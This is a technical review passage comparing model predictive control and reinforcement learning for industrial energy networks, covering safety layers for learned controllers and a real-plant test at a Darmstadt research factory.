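An operator can combine MPC with reinforcement learning, and *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) surveys several ways to do so. A neural network can set a target, such as how much heat to store by the evening, and MPC can then find the cheapest way to reach it within the plant's limits. Alternatively, MPC can make the schedule and a neural network can add a learned correction. The correction could compensate for an engine that always produces less heat than the model predicts, but it can also push an action outside the limits that MPC enforced.

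Learning can also estimate the value of the energy left in storage at the end of MPC's horizon. MPC could then plan only a few hours ahead without emptying the store, because the estimate would include the benefit of stored heat the next morning. Parisio calls combining MPC with learning a promising direction for integrated energy systems.

Oliveira da Silva, Dabiri and De Schutter (2025), in *Integrating Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control with Applications to Microgrids*, divide the decisions by type. Their neural network chooses all the on/off variables over the horizon, $\delta$, and an optimizer calculates the continuous outputs, $p$:

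$$\min_{p}\; c^{\top}\begin{pmatrix}p\\ \delta\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{subject to}\quad G\begin{pmatrix}p\\ \delta\end{pmatrix}\le b$$

Here, $c$ contains the costs, while $G$ and $b$ describe the plant and its limits. Once $\delta$ is fixed, the mixed-integer problem becomes a linear program, which can be solved quickly and predictably. The network estimates a separate set of values for each time step, which avoids listing every combination of on/off choices over the horizon.

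The network was trained on 2022 Dutch demand and renewable-energy data and tested on 2021 data, using a simulated microgrid with generators, storage and a grid connection. With a 24-hour horizon, the cost was 0.76% above the optimum, and the longest calculation was 16 times shorter than with full optimization. With shorter horizons, the cost was 0.2–0.6% above the optimum, and the longest calculation was 9 to 13 times shorter.

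With the 24-hour horizon, the on/off choices left no workable schedule in 11 of every 1,000 cases. At one decision every half hour, this would be about one failure every two days, if the test cases are typical of normal operation. When this happens, Oliveira da Silva and colleagues suggest trying the network's second choice or, if there is time, solving the full problem. A network trained only to copy optimal schedules came even closer to the lowest cost, exceeding it by 0.18%, but failed in 94 of every 1,000 cases. All these results come from a simulation with invented electricity prices and no modelling errors.

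### When each method tends to win

Reiter and colleagues list 17 practical comparisons of MPC and reinforcement learning, from power systems to drone racing. Most researchers who had a good model found that MPC performed better. Its cost advantage was 16% in a study of building temperatures and below 4% in two other studies. Mixed-integer optimization with perfect foresight also performed slightly better than the learned controllers at the frozen-food factory.

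Reinforcement learning outperformed MPC in some studies where the MPC relied on a poor model, including the one by Ceusters and colleagues. According to the survey, however, these studies did not test robust control, which plans for a range of possible model errors. They therefore show that learning can beat simple MPC with a poor model, but not that it beats the best available alternative.

For an industrial energy network, MPC is the stronger option when engineers can model the equipment well, forecasts are useful, and storage or strict temperature limits are important. Learning is more attractive when a linear model can't capture how the machines behave and a detailed simulator is available for training. It may also help when forecasts are unreliable or the optimization takes too long. These tendencies come from a small number of studies, nearly all of them simulations. Only 5 of the 17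 comparisons in the survey included real-world experiments, and none of these took place in a factory. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* adds a comparison in real homes.

### Computing time and engineering effort

Several studies have measured how much faster learned controllers are once trained. In the simpler system that Ceusters and colleagues studied, MPC took about 11 seconds per time step on average, and the learned controllers took 3 milliseconds. In the more complex system, MPC usually needed a fraction of a second, but its slowest calculation took nearly eight minutes. Every calculation still finished within the 15 minutes available, so the learned controllers' speed had no practical value. At Osimo, both controllers needed only milliseconds.

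Preparing the learned controllers took much longer. In the study by Ceusters and colleagues, a single training run lasted between 26 and 61 minutes, but finding good settings for the complex system took about 50 days of computing for each algorithm. They suggest that these settings may transfer to other plants, which would reduce the computing time, but say this needs more research.

Engineering effort is harder to compare because none of these studies reports how many hours people spent on each method. Ceusters and colleagues argue that learning saves money because nobody has to build and maintain a plant model. However, someone still had to build the simulators in which their agents trained, which had about 2,500 equations each.

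Mugnini and colleagues needed great effort to find a suitable model for MPC and repeated trials to set the reward for reinforcement learning. They could not rule out that better settings existed.

The studies also disagree about which method adapts more easily when a plant changes. Ceusters and colleagues count adaptability as a strength of learning, while Reiter and colleagues count it as a strength of MPC. Mugnini and colleagues see advantages in both, since engineers can easily revise an MPC program but only a learned controller could keep improving while it runs.

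## Methods that keep a learned controller within limits, and what their guarantees assume

Model predictive control (MPC) keeps a plant within its limits by including them as constraints in its optimization problem. A neural network converts measurements into an action, and nothing in that calculation rules out an action that overloads the grid connection or leaves a process without heat. Researchers have tried training the network to avoid such actions and checking each action before it reaches the plant.

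### Why penalties are not enough

A reward penalty discourages violations, but the agent will still risk one when the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty. Suppose leaving a boiler off saves €12 an hour but carries a 1% hourly risk of a heat shortage, penalized at €500. The expected penalty is only €5 an hour, so the agent leaves the boiler off, and a shortage occurs about once every 100 hours.

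A penalty above €1,200 would reverse this decision, but only if the agent had estimated the 1% risk correctly. Its estimates are least reliable for rare events because the training data contains few examples of them.

In *Optimal Energy System Scheduling Using A Constraint-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Shengren, Vergara and colleagues (2023) trained four standard algorithms on a simulated site with three generators, solar panels, a battery and a grid connection of only 30 kW. Although the reward penalized any difference between supply and demand, the average imbalance at the end of training was still about 65 kW with DDPG and PPO, 304 kW with TD3 and 807 kW with SAC.

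### Constrained learning

A constrained Markov decision process keeps violations separate from the reward. In each step, the agent receives a reward $r_t$ and a violation cost $c_t$, such as the number of degrees by which the supply water is too cold. Training then looks for the policy with the highest return whose expected violations stay within a budget $d$:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\right]\le d$$

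The usual way to solve this is the Lagrangian method, which combines the two sums using a multiplier $\lambda$:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\right]-\lambda\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\right]-d\right)$$

Training alternates between two updates. The first improves the policy with $\lambda$ as an ordinary penalty weight. The second measures the average violation, $J_c$, and adjusts the weight:

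$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(J_c-d)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. The weight rises while violations exceed the budget and falls when they are below it. Engineers therefore choose a budget, such as a number of degree-hours per day, instead of guessing how many euros a degree is worth.

The budget limits only the average violation. If the water may be too cold by an average of one degree-hour a day, then, ignoring discounting, a controller meets the budget whether the water is 1 °C too cold for an hour every day or 10 °C too cold for one hour in every ten days. A production process might tolerate the first pattern but stop under the second. The agent can also exceed the budget during training, while $\lambda$ is still adjusting, and in conditions that the training data did not include.

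Ceusters, Ramirez Camargo and colleagues (2022), in *Safe reinforcement learning for multi-energy management systems with known constraint functions*, distinguish three levels of safety. Soft constraints discourage violations, chance constraints hold with a stated probability, and hard constraints hold at every step. Hard constraints generally require a safety layer, a program that checks each action and replaces any that would break a limit.

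### Projection to the nearest allowed action

OptLayer, a method from robotics, replaces a forbidden action with the nearest allowed one. If $\tilde a$ is the action that the agent proposes in state $s$, the safety layer solves

$$a^{\text{safe}}=\arg\min_a\;\tfrac12\lVert a-\tilde a\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad c_j(s,a)\le 0\ \text{ for every limit } j$$

Each constraint function $c_j$ is positive when an action would break limit $j$. If the proposed action breaks no limit, it passes through unchanged.

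For example, a site might have a load of 3 MW, a CHP unit that produces 1 MW of electricity and a grid import limit of 4 MW. If the agent requests another 2.5 MW for an electric boiler, the site would have to import 3 − 1 + 2.5 = 4.5 MW. The safety layer therefore cuts the boiler to 2 MW, which brings the import to 4 MW.

If the meter shows 3 MW but the true load is 3.3 MW, the import is 4.3 MW, which still exceeds the limit even though the safety layer solved its problem correctly. The same happens if the reading is right but the load rises by 0.3 MW before the next decision.

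Engineers can allow for this error with a margin. If the error never exceeds 0.3 MW, holding the calculated import to 3.7 MW keeps the true import at or below 4 MW. The boiler can then use only 1.7 MW, even in hours when the reading is exact.

The nearest action is not necessarily the cheapest, because gas and electricity prices do not affect the safety layer's choice. If the layer can also change the CHP output, it cuts the boiler output by 0.25 MW and raises the CHP output by 0.25 MW, because two small changes give a smaller squared distance than one large one.

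### SafeFallback and GiveSafe

Ceusters and colleagues proposed two methods in 2022 that do not need to solve an optimization problem. SafeFallback relies on a simple rule that engineers already trust:

1. The agent proposes an action, and the program checks it against the constraint functions.
2. If the action passes, the plant carries it out. If not, the plant carries out the rule's action instead.
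3. The agent learns from the action that the plant carried out. After a rejection, it also receives a second record, which pairs its own proposal with the same result minus a penalty.

GiveSafe needs no rule for replacing an action that fails the check. Each time an action fails, the agent receives a penalty and proposes another, until one passes. The published procedure sets no maximum number of attempts. Without random noise, a trained TD3 policy would keep proposing the same forbidden action, so a live plant would need added noise or a way to end the loop.

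Ceusters and colleagues tested both methods with TD3 on the more complex simulated system from their comparison with MPC, without its backup generator. The fallback rule runs the CHP unit first and uses the boiler for the rest of the heat. The agents trained for 15 simulated years, and the test covered one week:

| Method | Score before training | Score after training | Heat imbalance before | Heat imbalance after |
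|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 35.5% | 100% | 146.0% | 21.0% |
| OptLayer | 77.8% | 104.0% | 15.6% | 10.4% |
| GiveSafe | 82.8% | 98.2% | 15.0% | 10.0% |
| SafeFallback | 94.6% | 102.9% | 7.0% | 10.1% |

The score combines energy cost with a penalty for supplying too much or too little heat, and the trained agent without protection scores 100%. A score of 94.6% means that the combined cost and penalty were about 6% higher than for that agent. The heat imbalance is the difference between heat production and demand, as a share of demand.

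The scores before training measure how each method handles random proposals. SafeFallback's high score is little evidence of learning, because most of these proposals failed the check and the fallback rule ran the plant most of the time.

Ceusters and colleagues call these limits hard, but they allow a heat imbalance of up to 15%, a tolerance they describe as relatively high and chose to reduce computing time. The trained agents used this tolerance because producing slightly too little heat saves money, and SafeFallback's imbalance rose from 7.0% to 10.1% during training. A factory process that needs its full heat supply would require a much tighter limit. OptLayer at first exceeded even the 15% tolerance because its constraint functions used simple linear approximations of the equipment.

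### Combining projection with a fallback rule

Projection works well when a proposal is almost acceptable. But if an untrained agent requests 6 MW for the boiler in the grid-limit example, the nearest allowed value is 2 MW, and there is little reason to think that this is a sensible setting. *An adaptive safety layer with hard constraints for safe reinforcement learning* (Ceusters, Putratama and colleagues, 2023) therefore combines projection with the fallback rule in a method called OptLayerPolicy. The method calculates the distance from the proposal to the nearest allowed action. If this distance is below a threshold, the plant carries out that action, and otherwise it follows the fallback rule.

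The study also introduced GreyOptLayerPolicy, which corrects its own constraint functions. It compares the predicted heat output of the heat pump and the store with their actual output, and trains small neural networks to predict the error. The next table shows results for the same simulated system after 10 years of training:

| Method | Score before training | Score after training | Heat imbalance after | Average computing time per step |
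|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback rule alone | 97.2% | No training | 6.3% | 0.05 s |
| SafeFallback | 95.3% | 102.8% | 9.9% | 0.06 s |
| OptLayer | 86.1% | 103.4% | 6.1% | 0.29 s |
| OptLayerPolicy | 92.4% | 103.2% | 6.2% | 0.26 s |
| GreyOptLayerPolicy | 92.2% | 104.9% | 6.5% | 1.94 s |

OptLayerPolicy started well above OptLayer but finished slightly below it, so the fallback rule helped only early in training. OptLayer started at 77.8% in the 2022 study and at 86.1% in this later one, probably because the later study used more accurate constraint functions.

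The first row is the most useful for an operator. It shows that a rule with a few if/else conditions scored 97.2% and balanced heat about as well as the best trained agents. After ten simulated years of training, the total cost, including the heat penalty, was about 6% lower than the rule's with OptLayerPolicy and 7% lower with GreyOptLayerPolicy. The saving is worthwhile, but it comes from a single simulated test week, and a better rule might achieve part of it. The trained agents also made little use of the battery.

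About 5 percentage points of each imbalance may come from the simulation, which leaves out the PID controllers that would correct small errors in a real plant. The rest probably comes from errors in the constraint functions. Ceusters and colleagues observe that the agents push the plant to the edge of what the safety layer allows and so exploit any error in that layer. If the layer overestimates the heat pump's output, for example, the agent can save money by supplying too little heat without failing the check.

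More accurate constraint functions did not remove this problem. GreyOptLayerPolicy reduced their average error from 3.6% to 1.1% of the operating range for the heat pump, and from 4.2% to 2.2% for the heat store. Costs fell, but the heat imbalance was slightly higher than with OptLayer. Ceusters and colleagues explain that inaccurate constraint functions had rejected some acceptable actions, and the resulting penalties made the agents more cautious.

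All the methods were fast enough for decisions every 15 minutes, since the slowest step took about 10 seconds. A later trial in real homes used OptLayerPolicy. The Darmstadt controller has a simpler fallback on real equipment.

### Solving the trained network as an optimization problem

Projection corrects an action after the network has chosen it. MIP-DQN, the method that Shengren and colleagues propose, instead finds the best action among those that satisfy the limits. Training works much as in DDPG, but afterwards the program discards the actor and keeps only the critic, $Q$. In each time step, a solver then looks for the allowed action with the highest estimated value:

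$$\max_a\; Q(s,a)\quad\text{subject to the power balance and the limits on how fast generators can change output}$$

A standard solver can handle this because the critic consists of simple units. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs to get a number $h$, then outputs $h$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. A binary variable $z$ expresses the same calculation in linear form:

$$h=y-v,\qquad y\ge 0,\quad v\ge 0,\qquad z=1\Rightarrow y=0,\qquad z=0\Rightarrow v=0$$

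Here $y$ is the unit's output, and $v$ is the size of any negative part of $h$. If $h=2$, the only solution is $y=2$ and $v=0$. If $h=-3$, it is $y=0$ and $v=3$. The critic in this study has three layers of 64 units, so the problem has about 192 binary variables, regardless of how many generators the site has.

Shengren and colleagues tested the method on 30 days that they had not used in training:

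| Algorithm | Cost above the optimum with perfect foresight | Average power imbalance | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIP-DQN | 13.7% | 0 MW | 17 s |
| TD3 | 31.5% | 0.06 MW | 4.9 s |
| DDPG | 47.3% | 0.14 MW | 4.3 s |
| PPO | 52.4% | 0.15 MW | 4.3 s |

The zero in the first row depends on the simulation giving the solver the exact demand for the hour. If the demand reading were wrong, MIP-DQN would make the same 0.3 MW error as projection does in the grid-limit example. MIP-DQN also offers no protection during training, when only the reward penalty discourages an imbalance.

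In addition, the solver enforces limits only on the present action. The three generators can raise their combined output by at most 400 kW in an hour. If demand jumps by more than the generators, the battery and the grid connection can cover, no action satisfies the power balance, and only an earlier decision to keep the battery charged could have prevented this. The critic may have learned to account for such jumps, but there is no guarantee that it has.

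MIP-DQN also loses part of a neural network's speed advantage because it has to solve a mixed-integer problem at every step, as MPC does. The study did not compare the two.

### Keeping enough energy for a grid outage

Some limits concern what might happen later. For example, a site that must be able to run for an hour after losing its grid connection has to keep enough stored energy for that hour whenever the grid is working.

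Reachable-set methods calculate how much energy is enough by working backwards from the end of the outage. Let $X$ be the set of storage levels within the equipment's limits. At the end of the outage, any level in $X$ is acceptable. For each earlier step, the safe set contains the levels from which some possible action leads to the next safe set:

$$S_{t-1}=\{x\in X:\ \text{some possible action takes the store from } x \text{ into } S_t\}$$

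The calculation has to go step by step because a shortfall can come before the surplus that would offset it. Suppose that during a two-hour outage, a site uses 0.5 MWh more than it generates in the first hour and generates 0.3 MWh more than it uses in the second. Its net shortfall is only 0.2 MWh, but a battery holding that much would run out in the first hour. Calculating backwards shows that the site could start the second hour with an empty battery, so it needs 0.5 MWh at the start of the first.

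Eichelbeck, Markgraf and Althoff (2022), in *Contingency-constrained economic dispatch with safe reinforcement learning*, applied this method to a simulated household with solar panels and two batteries. Every minute, the safety layer calculates which battery levels would be enough for a one-hour outage and moves the agent's action to the nearest one that keeps the batteries within that set. The table shows results for 50 simulated days:

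| Controller | Largest shortfall in stored energy | Average daily cost compared with penalties only |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and run with the outage check | 0.00000006 kWh | +7% |
| Trained with the check, run without it | 0.40 kWh | +6% |
| Trained with penalties only | 0.67 kWh | Baseline |

The tiny shortfall in the first row comes from the solver's numerical tolerance. The safety layer never took more than 0.23 seconds, which is fast enough for decisions every minute. The extra cost comes from keeping energy in reserve. The middle row shows that training with a safety layer makes an agent somewhat safer, but the operator still cannot remove the layer afterwards.

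The guarantee holds only if forecast errors stay within known bounds. Eichelbeck and colleagues created their forecasts by adding a limited amount of noise to measured data, so the errors were small by design. The batteries and solar panels must also be large enough to supply the site throughout the outage. A factory would be harder to protect, because its CHP unit may need time to start and its processes may need heat as well as electricity. The same calculation could include a heat store, but would also need a model of the store and a forecast of heat demand.

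### How projection affects learning

A safety layer can also make training harder. In the grid-limit example, it reduces requests for 2.5, 3 and 5 MW to 2 MW, so all three earn the same reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing. The reward does not indicate that 2.5 MW is closer to an acceptable request than 5 MW.

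The paper compares two ways to connect the safety layer to the learning algorithm. In the first, the layer is part of the environment, and the agent has to learn its effect from the results alone. In the second, the layer is the final part of the policy, and training calculates how a small change in the network's output would change the corrected action. If the request is above 2 MW, a small change has no effect because the boiler stays at 2 MW, so the network receives no information about how to improve.

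In theory, the best possible policy performs equally well in both arrangements. For A2C, an algorithm related to PPO that learns the value of states, Markgraf and colleagues prove that even the individual training updates are identical. In their simulations with TD3, putting the safety layer in the environment worked clearly better for stabilizing a drone, navigating around obstacles, and heating a building while electricity prices vary. Results were similar for balancing a pendulum.

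A penalty that grows with the size of the correction reduces the problem, because 5 MW then earns a lower reward than 2.5 MW. SafeFallback and OptLayerPolicy subtract the same amount for every rejected action, so they do not have this benefit. With penalties of this kind and similar changes, a layer in the policy performed at least as well as one in the environment on all four tasks, but took 3 to 12 times as long to train. For a plant operator, the environment version is the simpler starting point because it works with any learning algorithm.

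The analysis assumes that the allowed actions form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two allowed actions is also allowed. Engines with a minimum load violate this assumption because they can be off but cannot run below that minimum. For the frozen-food factory's engine, a requested output of 1.5 MW is roughly midway between zero and the minimum of about 3 MW, so a tiny change in the request can determine whether the engine runs.

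### Choosing among on/off actions in a steel plant

The steel-plant controller that Paizulamu and colleagues published in August 2026 addresses this difficulty for on/off decisions. Unlike an ordinary mask, it transfers the probability of each forbidden action mainly to similar allowed actions. The share that allowed action $b$ receives from forbidden action $a$ is

$$\omega(b\mid a)=\frac{\bar\pi(b)\,e^{-d(a,b)/\tau}}{\sum_{c}\bar\pi(c)\,e^{-d(a,c)/\tau}}$$

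where $\bar\pi(b)$ is the probability of $b$ after ordinary masking, $d(a,b)$ is the fraction of on/off decisions that differ between the two actions, the sum covers all allowed actions, and $\tau$ is 0.1.

For example, a network controlling six on/off decisions in a plant might propose a forbidden combination. One allowed combination differs from the proposal in a single decision and another in three, and the network scores both equally. An ordinary mask would split the probability evenly between them. The formula gives about 97% to the nearer one, so the plant usually does something close to what the network proposed.

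The paper also proves that every allowed action leaves at least one allowed action in the next step, which most MPC schemes for energy networks do not guarantee. The proof depends on processing times. In this plant, melting a batch takes at least 40 minutes and refining takes at most 30, so the refining furnace is free before the next batch arrives. A similar condition covers casting. If a fault kept the refining furnace busy for an hour, the proof would no longer apply, and molten steel might have to wait longer than the 10 minutes allowed.

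A Lagrangian budget discourages the network from proposing forbidden actions. It limits the average correction to 5% of the on/off decisions. According to the paper's formula, the average probability of a forbidden proposal is then at most 5% times the number of decisions. With nine decisions, one for each main machine on the three production lines, this bound is 45%, so the budget guarantees little by itself. The observed probability fell substantially during training, but the plant still needs the action check in operation.

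### Limits that no action can satisfy

Every safety layer assumes that at least one action satisfies all the limits. In the grid-limit example, suppose that production needs 2.5 MW of heat and the electric boiler is the only source. Cutting the boiler to 2 MW protects the grid connection but leaves production short of heat, so no setting satisfies both limits. A fallback rule cannot solve this because it controls the same equipment, and SafeFallback applies the rule's action without checking it. Engineers therefore have to decide in advance which limit takes priority, or install a gas boiler as a reserve. The independent devices that protect people and equipment, which functional safety standards cover, also have to stay in place.

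Slow equipment can create the same situation. Suppose a heat store must stay above 70 °C, cools by 0.2 °C a minute when unheated, and depends on a boiler that takes 15 minutes to deliver heat. The store loses 3 °C in that time, so the boiler has to start before the temperature falls below 73 °C. A check of only the current temperature would let the agent leave the boiler off at 72 °C, when it is already too late to prevent a violation.

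The two studies by Ceusters and colleagues do not test this kind of problem. They leave out minimum runtimes and limits on how fast equipment can change its output, and they assume the grid connection is always large enough.

### Are limits easier to specify than a plant model?

Ceusters and colleagues argue that safety layers still take less engineering work than MPC, because engineers have to specify only the limits and do not need a complete plant model or forecasts of demand, weather and prices. This is clearly true for the grid limit, because its constraint function only adds up a few power values.

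Checking the heat balance requires much more, because the safety layer must predict how much heat the boiler, heat pump, CHP unit and store will deliver at any setting. In the 2022 study, Ceusters and colleagues trained a statistical model for each unit on past operating data from a simulator, with average errors between 4 and 13 kW. A real plant would need a heat meter on each unit and records that cover a wide range of settings, which it may not have if it has always followed the same rules. Efficiencies also change as equipment ages. According to the 2023 study, accurate constraint functions are not always easy to provide.

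For limits that depend on the future, the advantage over MPC shrinks further. The outage check needs the battery efficiencies, the storage limits, and forecasts of demand and generation with known error bounds, which is most of what MPC would need apart from prices and costs. Eichelbeck and colleagues argue that the safety model can still be much simpler than the real plant, as long as it covers everything the plant might do. For example, a model that assumes a boiler takes between 5 and 20 minutes to start does not need to predict the exact time. But the safety layer must then always allow for 20 minutes, so the plant keeps more heat in reserve and saves less.

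No study described here measured the engineering hours needed for both a safety layer and MPC at the same plant. Ceusters and colleagues left MPC out of both safety studies because engineers can include the limits in it directly. Leaving it out is reasonable when comparing safety layers, but the ability to include limits directly is also a reason for an operator to consider MPC first.

A safety layer would be more clearly useful if it let an agent learn on the real plant, because engineers could avoid building a detailed simulator. Ceusters and colleagues write that this would require a sufficiently accurate safety layer and suitable training settings, and they found their settings by repeated trials in simulation. Learning would still be slow, since GreyOptLayerPolicy needed about 17 months of simulated operation to overtake OptLayer in the 2023 study. A factory would run for those months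 on a controller that was still experimenting within its limits.

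## The Darmstadt test: a learned controller on a factory heating network

Running the controller on real equipment is the surest way to find out how much a simulator's errors matter. Few researchers have done this in an industrial energy system. Lademann and colleagues identify two tests, both at the ETA Research Factory in Darmstadt, whose heating network served as an example earlier.

The more recent test, published in 2026, compared a learned controller with the factory's own rules. In simulation, the learned controller cut operating costs by 18%. On the real network, costs were about 4% higher than under the rules, and the supply water fell further below its target temperature. Researchers call this kind of performance loss the simulation-to-reality gap.

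### The heating network and its controller

Two CHP units and a condensing boiler burn gas to heat water for production and for the building. The network has two heat stores. The controller can charge and discharge the active store, which has vacuum insulation and a layering system that keeps hot water above cold. The controller cannot operate the buffer store, which sits between the heat producers and the consumers. The buffer warms when the producers deliver more heat than the consumers use, and cools when they deliver less.

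The factory has three thermal networks, and the researchers chose this one because the weather hardly affects it. They could also set the production mode, the heat demand and the electricity demand of the rest of the factory. This let them test different controllers under nearly the same conditions, which would not be possible in an ordinary factory.

The learned controller, trained with PPO, makes a decision every 180 seconds. The active store can discharge, stay idle or charge, and the boiler and two CHP units have three settings each, which gives 81 joint actions. A mask enforces the three-hour minimum CHP runtime, so starting a unit fixes its state for 60 time steps.

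The controller observes three temperatures in each store, the total heat demand, the state of each device, the CHP runtimes, the factory's operating mode, the electricity demand and current energy prices. It receives no forecasts and does not observe how much heat each unit produces or how much gas and electricity the network uses. The factory could have supplied all of these signals, but the designers left them out because most industrial plants have fewer sensors. Leaving them out makes the test more realistic but harder.

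The controller trained in a simulator written in Modelica, a language for describing physical systems by their equations. The simulator includes the factory's equipment and its local control logic. Each training episode covered seven days of recorded demand and prices, with varied starting temperatures in the thermal stores.

The old rules take over when the temperature in the middle of the buffer store leaves the range of 45–85 °C during production, or 40–85 °C when the network serves only the building. The learned controller resumes once the temperature is back in range. During production, the supply target is 70 °C at the top of the buffer, far above the 45 °C lower limit, so the learned controller can supply water well below the target without triggering the fallback.

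### The results

The table compares the two controllers. Cost and emissions are per kilowatt-hour, which makes tests of different lengths easier to compare. The temperature shortfall is how far the top of the buffer store was below its target, in kelvin (1 K is the same size as 1 °C).

| Measure | Rules, simulation (90 days) | Learned, simulation (90 days) | Rules, real plant (3 days) | Learned, real plant (3 days) |
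|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (ct/kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Temperature shortfall (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
| Mean CHP runtime (hours) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ emissions (g/kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |
| Total reward | −1,839 | −1,345 | −95 | −297 |

In simulation, the learned controller did better on everything except the length of CHP runs. The average run fell from 15.6 to 4.4 hours, which means about three and a half times as many starts for the same operating time. The shorter runs still met the manufacturer's minimum average of three hours.

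On the real plant, the temperature shortfall was more than three times as large under the learned controller as under the rules. If 3.5 K is an average over the whole test, the water could have been much colder at times, so a plant operator would want to see the full temperature record.

The shortfall also explains most of the poor total reward. In simulation, the learned controller lost 15 points per day and the rules lost 20. On the real plant, the learned controller lost 99 points per day, more than six times its loss in simulation, and the rules lost 32. The rules did somewhat worse than in simulation possibly because the three days were harder than average or the stores started colder.

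Lademann and colleagues describe the controller as operationally stable in both settings. It ran for three days on real equipment, and emissions were 1.4% lower than under the rules. But they do not report how often the fallback took over. If the old rules ran the plant for part of the test, some of the results in the last column are due to those rules.

### Weaknesses already visible in simulation

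The controller behaved in the same unusual way in both settings. It kept the active store on all the time, frequently alternating between charging and discharging, and never used the second CHP unit.

Moving water in and out of the active store made the network slower to heat up and cool down, as if it contained more water. This helped keep temperatures steady, but it did not shift CHP operation to the hours when electricity is expensive. Leaving one unit idle also limited the possible saving. In the earlier two-hour example, the cheapest plan was to run both units in the first hour, which this controller would never do.

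A weakness in the reward may have encouraged the constant switching. The reward penalizes switching a device on, but a store that alternates between charging and discharging is never off. If the penalty covers only switch-ons, the agent can reverse the flow without being penalized. The three-hour mask does not prevent these reversals, because it applies only to the CHP units.

Lademann and colleagues give three explanations for the failure to exploit price swings: missing forecasts, the design of the reward and the discount factor.

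The lack of forecasts should be the easiest problem to correct. Demand may be hard to predict, but the factory's tariff follows the day-ahead market, where an auction sets the next day's prices by early afternoon. A controller could therefore always know the prices for at least the next ten hours. The published list of inputs also omits the hour and the weekday, which would have given the agent some idea of when production usually starts and when electricity is usually cheap.

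Some researchers consider it normal for a controller to work without forecasts. The learned controller in *Reinforcement Learning for Model-Free Control of a Cooling Network*, for instance, receives no forecast of demand. This may work well where the plant has little storage, but it is a greater disadvantage at a site with a large heat store.

None of the three explanations fully accounts for the idle CHP unit. The agent may have settled on a local optimum, a strategy that is better than similar ones but far from the best. *AI for the operational optimization of energy systems* (Panten, 2025), a presentation by the head of the energy-software company etalytics, includes local optima, on/off decisions and delayed effects in a critical discussion of learned control. The minimum runtime could make a local optimum more likely. If the agent starts the second unit at a bad moment during training,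 the unit has to keep running for 60 steps, so nearly all early trials may look bad.

Researchers could test these explanations in simulation, where the behaviour also appears. They could add known electricity prices to the inputs, raise the discount factor or penalize switching the store between charging and discharging, one at a time, and see whether the second unit starts to run. These changes might improve the strategy, but they would not explain why the water was colder on the real plant.

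### What was lost on the real plant

The simulated test covered 90 days and the real one only three, so comparing the learned controller's results directly mixes errors in the simulator with differences in demand, prices and starting temperatures. The rules provide a partial correction, since both controllers faced similar conditions within each setting. If $J$ is the operating cost, the change in the learned controller's advantage is

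$$\big(J^{\text{rules}}_{\text{sim}}-J^{\text{learned}}_{\text{sim}}\big)-\big(J^{\text{rules}}_{\text{real}}-J^{\text{learned}}_{\text{real}}\big)=(8.8-7.2)-(8.3-8.6)=1.9\ \text{ct/kWh}$$

Of this, 1.4 ct came from higher costs under the learned controller and 0.5 ct from lower costs under the rules.

The learned controller's efficiency was almost the same in simulation (72.1%) and on the real plant (72.4%). Its advantage disappeared because the rules' efficiency rose from 69.7% to 74.7%. The three days may have suited the rules. But if the simulator underestimates how efficiently the rules run the real plant, part of the 18% saving came from that error rather than from better control.

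The 18% figure is also hard to explain from the published results. For the same useful output, raising efficiency from 69.7% to 72.1% saves only about 3% of the energy. The rest of the saving must come from the mix of gas, purchased electricity and CHP electricity, or from maintenance and the timing of purchases. The paper does not show how much each contributed. The controller made little use of price changes.

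The temperature results are the clearest evidence of a problem in transferring the learned controller from simulation to the real network. Under the rules, the temperature shortfall was 1.1 K in both, so the real network could stay close to its target during the test. Under the learned controller, the shortfall rose from 0.9 K in simulation to 3.5 K on the real network. The long time step cannot explain this by itself, because the controller also made decisions every 180 seconds in simulation.

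A plausible cause is the constant use of the active store. Each flow reversal can disturb the layers in the tank and moves water through pipes that may have cooled. A small error in how the simulator models these effects would hardly matter under a strategy that charges the store once a day, but could add up under one that reverses the flow many times. Lademann and colleagues did not test this explanation.

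Lademann and colleagues write that learning was less promising on the real plant for all four measures in the upper part of the table, but the average CHP run under the learned controller rose from 4.4 to 10.8 hours, nearly as long as under the rules. The longer runs may not be an improvement, because the controller may have kept the unit running in response to water that stayed below its target.

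### Calibrating the simulator

The researchers had already tried to reduce the gap by calibrating the simulator, a process also called parameter identification. A program adjusts uncertain values in the model, such as an efficiency or a heat-loss coefficient, until the simulated measurements $\hat y_t$ are as close as possible to the real ones, $y_t$:

$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_{\theta_{\min}\le\theta\le\theta_{\max}}\;\sum_t\big\lVert y_t-\hat y_t(\theta)\big\rVert^2$$

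Here $\theta$ stands for all the uncertain values, and engineers choose the limits so that each one stays physically reasonable.

Lademann, Clement and colleagues describe an earlier calibration of the same network in *Framework for the Development and Sim2Real Transfer of Control Strategies*. Over 24 hours, the simulator underestimated electricity use by 13.3% and gas use by 11.6%. Lademann (2025) published data from the live experiments and the calibration in *Supplementary Material*. For the 2026 test, the errors were 6% for electricity and 5% for gas over two days. The simulator therefore seems to have improved, but the two checks cover different periods, and one or two days cannot show how accurate it is over a year.

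Several of the calibrated values ended up at the edge of their permitted range, which usually means that a value outside the range would have fit the data better. For example, engineers might allow a boiler efficiency of 88–96%, and the calibration might settle on 96%. The real boiler may be even more efficient, but more likely the gas meter reads low or the model overestimates a heat loss somewhere else, and the high efficiency compensates. The totals then look right in the calibration period even though the model has the wrong cause, and the error can show up when a controller runs the plant differently.

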